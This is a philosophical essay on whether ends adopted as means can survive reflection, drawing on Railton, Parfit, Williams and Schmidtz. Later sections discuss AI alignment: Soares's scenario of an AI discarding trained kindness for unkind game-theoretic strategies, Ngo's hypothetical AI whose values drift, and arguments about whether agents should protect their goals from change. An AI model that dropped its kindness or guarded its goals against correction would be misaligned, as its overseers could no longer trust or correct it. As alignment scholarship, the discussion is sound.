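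Weighing seems the best arrangement in the table, but it undermines some ends. For example, a friend who compares each visit to you with other uses of the afternoon is a worse friend. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the philosopher Peter Railton addresses this problem by describing a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living in whatever way has the best results but doesn't insist on making each decision by thinking about results.

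Railton's example is Juan, whose wife Linda works in another city. They usually meet every other week. One week she sounds low, and he makes an extra trip to see her. The fare could have helped to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, which may well have done more good. Juan goes because he loves her, but he would change the way he lives if he came to believe that it was morally indefensible.

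Some invented numbers show how this could be better. Suppose Juan makes 20 extra trips over several years. Eighteen of them each do 10 units more good than sending the money would, and two each do 15 units less, for a total gain of 180 − 30 = 150. If he had weighed each trip, he would have skipped the two bad ones. But suppose Linda would have noticed the weighing, and this would have reduced the gain from each of the other 18 trips to 7 units, for a total of 126. Juan does more good by not weighing each trip, even though two of the trips he makes are wrong by his own deeper standard.

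The advantage depends on the figures, and weighing would be better if each bad trip did more than 27 units of harm. Juan therefore needs an occasional review, like the bond trader's. If he consulted his deeper standard before every trip, he would be weighing again, and if he never consulted it, love would have replaced that standard. Railton's condition requires that Juan would change if he saw a good reason to, but it doesn't specify how often he should look for one.

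### Theories that tell us not to believe them

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), considers agents who would do best by their own theory if they stopped believing it. He calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, everyone should believe some other theory. The self-interest theory might be self-effacing, because people who believe it may, like the two farmers, miss out on useful agreements.

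Parfit denies that this makes such a theory false. He imagines that Satan rules the universe, knows which theory of rationality is true, and arranges for anyone who believes it to suffer. People would then have good reason to get rid of their belief in the theory, but the theory would still be true.

He also denies that an action is rational just because it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. In an example from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence, such as inviting the robber to carry out the threat, is still irrational.

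Schmidtz and Parfit both separate the reason for acquiring a motive from the reason for acting on it, but they use the distinction for different purposes. Schmidtz holds that Kate's choice was rational and that she then has the ordinary reasons of someone who loves her work. Parfit argues that a good reason for acquiring a motive doesn't by itself provide a good reason for the acts that follow. The two views are compatible if love of surgery gives Kate reasons that the drug doesn't give the man. Unlike Kate, the drugged man is in a state he will recover from, and he will then be appalled.

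An agent that has made itself disbelieve its original theory also can't use it as a check. If Satan changed his mind and began to reward the true belief, the people who had lost it would have no reason to return to it. Railton's Juan avoids this problem because he still holds his deeper standard, even when he isn't thinking about it.

### Whether an end can survive knowledge of its origin

Juan's arrangement faces a difficulty that Bernard Williams raised against several indirect forms of utilitarianism. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he discusses theories that recommend dispositions such as honesty and loyalty for their good effects. An honest person thinks that lying to a friend is bad because it betrays the friend, and she doesn't regard honesty as a useful device. But when she steps back and applies the theory, she has to regard it as one.

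One way to keep the two views apart is to give them to different people, so that a few theorists know the real justification and everyone else is simply honest. Williams compares this to colonial government. Another way is for one person to hold both views at different times, thinking as a theorist only in quiet moments. Williams doubts that anyone can divide herself this way, because as a theorist she still has the dispositions she is supposed to be examining from outside.

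His objection is stronger the more an adopted end depends on a belief about why the thing matters, because discovering the end's origin can undermine that belief. Dana's pleasure in running doesn't depend on such a belief, so she can know that she started on her doctor's orders and enjoy the run just as much. But honesty may include the belief that lying is wrong whatever the results. Someone who learns that she holds this belief only because holding it has good results has lost her grounds for it.

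In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams later asked how people can treat trustworthiness as good in itself while knowing that societies need it. He proposed that something has intrinsic value if treating it as good in itself is necessary, or nearly necessary, for basic human purposes, and if people can coherently treat it that way.

Trustworthiness meets the first condition because, like promising, it becomes much less useful when people value it only for its usefulness. To meet the second condition, which rules out mere pretence, people must be able to explain what is good about being trustworthy in terms of other things they care about, such as friendship or not manipulating others. They still have those reasons after they learn why societies need trust.

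On this account, Dana can coherently care about free Sundays if she can say what she likes about them besides their usefulness. She might like having one day on which nobody can hire her. Free Sundays may not meet Williams's first condition, since people in general may not need to care about them, but Dana isn't claiming that they have intrinsic value for everyone.

This kind of coherence is fairly easy to achieve. Even a miser might sincerely explain that his hoard means security and independence. Schmidtz gives the more troubling example of a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because his devotion to it has weakened his capacity to care about anything else. He is completely satisfied with his choice and, on reflection, would make it again. But the choice has shaped his judgement, so his approval is poor evidence that he chose well. Schmidtz thinks we can still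 question the choice if the grandmaster has less to live for than he could have had, though he warns against judging quickly and against forcing anyone to give up chess.

### What reflection would keep

The AI researcher Nate Soares doubts that an end that began as a means would survive in a mind that was very good at reflecting. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues against the hope that training an AI system among other agents would make it kind. He says human kindness began as a means of forming alliances, which helped our ancestors have more children, and then became something people want for itself, like the evolved taste for food. He adds that other means, such as a reputation for honesty, could have served the same purpose.

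Soares imagines an AI system that acquires something like kindness during training, but only when it reasons about particular people. When it thinks about game theory in the abstract, it recommends unkind strategies. Soares says it might notice the conflict, decide that the game theory is right, and replace its kindness with tools that work as well "without mistaking the instrumental task for an end in-and-of-itself". He calls his specific examples implausible, but claims more generally that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can eventually lead to very different values.

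A reader of Soares's essay objected that efficiency alone can't justify removing kindness once it has become a final end. An agent can easily discard an inefficient tool if it has some other end to measure the tool by, but removing a final end changes what the agent wants. The agent therefore needs a standard for choosing between consistent sets of values, and the reader asked where it would come from. The reader also suggested that a habit of adopting other people's values might survive if the agent applied that habit when deciding how to resolve conflicts among its own values, though there is no reason to expect this without deliberate design.

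No standard for measuring change is neutral, because two reasonable measures can lead an agent to opposite characters. Suppose an agent is kind to people it meets and indifferent to people far away, and wants to treat everyone alike while changing itself as little as possible. It recognises ten kinds of situation, six involving people it meets and four involving distant people. If it counts kinds of situation, it should extend its kindness to distant people, because that changes its behaviour in four kinds, while dropping its kindness changes it in six. But suppose nine out of ten of the people it affects are far away. If it counts people, it should drop its kindness, because that changes how it treats 10 per cent of them, while extending its kindness changes how it treats 90 per cent.

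This supports Soares's claim that the outcome is sensitive, but it weakens the idea that the reflecting mind would be correcting a mistake. Someone who wants kindness for itself hasn't mistaken a means for an end just because kindness was once a means. She has made a mistake only if she believes something false about kindness or if her other values would lead her to reject it.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, describes the choice as a trade-off between simplicity and keeping existing values. *Value systematization* defines the term as the process by which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who cares about honesty, fairness and loyalty may come to think that all three matter because they increase welfare, and become a utilitarian. Her new value is simpler, but it may require her to give up some of her old judgements. Ngo calls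 the wish to keep existing values conservatism, and thinks utilitarians are people who care about simplicity far more than conservatism. A very conservative agent would keep its kindness even if that made its values less simple.

Values can also become narrower. In Ngo's hypothetical example, an AI system has learned to value acquiring resources and then goes through further training in which money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn it as much reward as valuing resources. If money is the simpler thing to value, the broader value may disappear. Money would then have changed from one means of getting resources into an end, and the old end would no longer constrain it.

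Ngo has also questioned whether ends and means are as separate as this discussion assumes. He compares values with the genes for chlorophyll, which look like something that plants exist to pass on because they have hardly changed while other genes have evolved around them. They persist because they came early and later genes came to depend on them, so that replacing them would now break too much, not because evolution specially favors them. He suggests that people likewise start with a few values and develop strategies for serving them, and that these strategies harden and give rise to further strategies until the early ones are difficult to remove.

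This plausibly explains why Dana's €100 rate lasted so long, since she had arranged her weeks around it. But it has exceptions as a general account of human values. One critic noted that people work for years at jobs they never come to love, and love other things the first time they try them. Another pointed out that the old distinction is still useful because only derived values depend on beliefs about what leads to what.

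A third critic compared subgoals to employees. A company hires people to help its founders, and those people hire others, until the staff push the founders around. The critic suggested that the founders would press a button that kept the company to its original purpose if doing so had no downside. Ngo's account explains why values drift, but the drift could still be a loss by the founders' standards. They would have less reason to press the button if, like Kate, they wanted the company to find purposes of its own.

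### Dropping a goal

The founders' button example assumes that an agent has reason to protect its present ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality gives it such a reason. They argue that abandoning a goal isn't a failure to pursue it, because the agent no longer has that goal afterwards.

Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines when a friend offers her cake on Tuesday. She never passed up a chance to achieve the goal while she had it, because there was no cake to eat on Monday.

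A critic replied that, judged by the goal Ronya has on Monday, keeping it is better, because she will refuse no cake on Tuesday if she keeps the goal and will refuse one if she drops it. Southan answered that Tuesday's refusal would fail the goal, but the goal would no longer be hers. He added that he was arguing only that agents wouldn't be irrational if they changed their goals, not predicting whether they will.

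Another critic, in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, suspected that the dispute was about the word "goal". The critic had in mind an agent that cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him willing to kill, because he wants there to be no murders, not just to avoid murder while he still objects to it.

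Schmidtz's version of the Ulysses story shows the difference between the two kinds of want. If Ulysses expects the Sirens to destroy his desire for broccoli, he doesn't mind and plans to eat something else, but if he expects them to destroy his desire to survive, he has himself tied to the mast. His desire for broccoli matters to him only while he has it, whereas he wants to survive even if he will later stop wanting to.

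The timing argument is right about broccoli, and about Ronya if cake is like broccoli to her, but it is much less convincing about survival. A mother who makes a will so that her child gets the house is acting for the sake of a time when she will have no goals. If she wants the child to have the house but doesn't bother to sign the will, she has failed today to take the means to her end, even though she won't be alive to be disappointed.

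Dana has ends of both kinds. If she stopped enjoying her runs and took up the guitar, she would lose nothing she now wants to protect. But suppose she expected that another few years of paid evening work would leave her caring about earning and no longer about her daughter. She might then be content and even approve of the change. Dana would still have a reason now to prevent it, because she wants her daughter to have a mother who cares about her.
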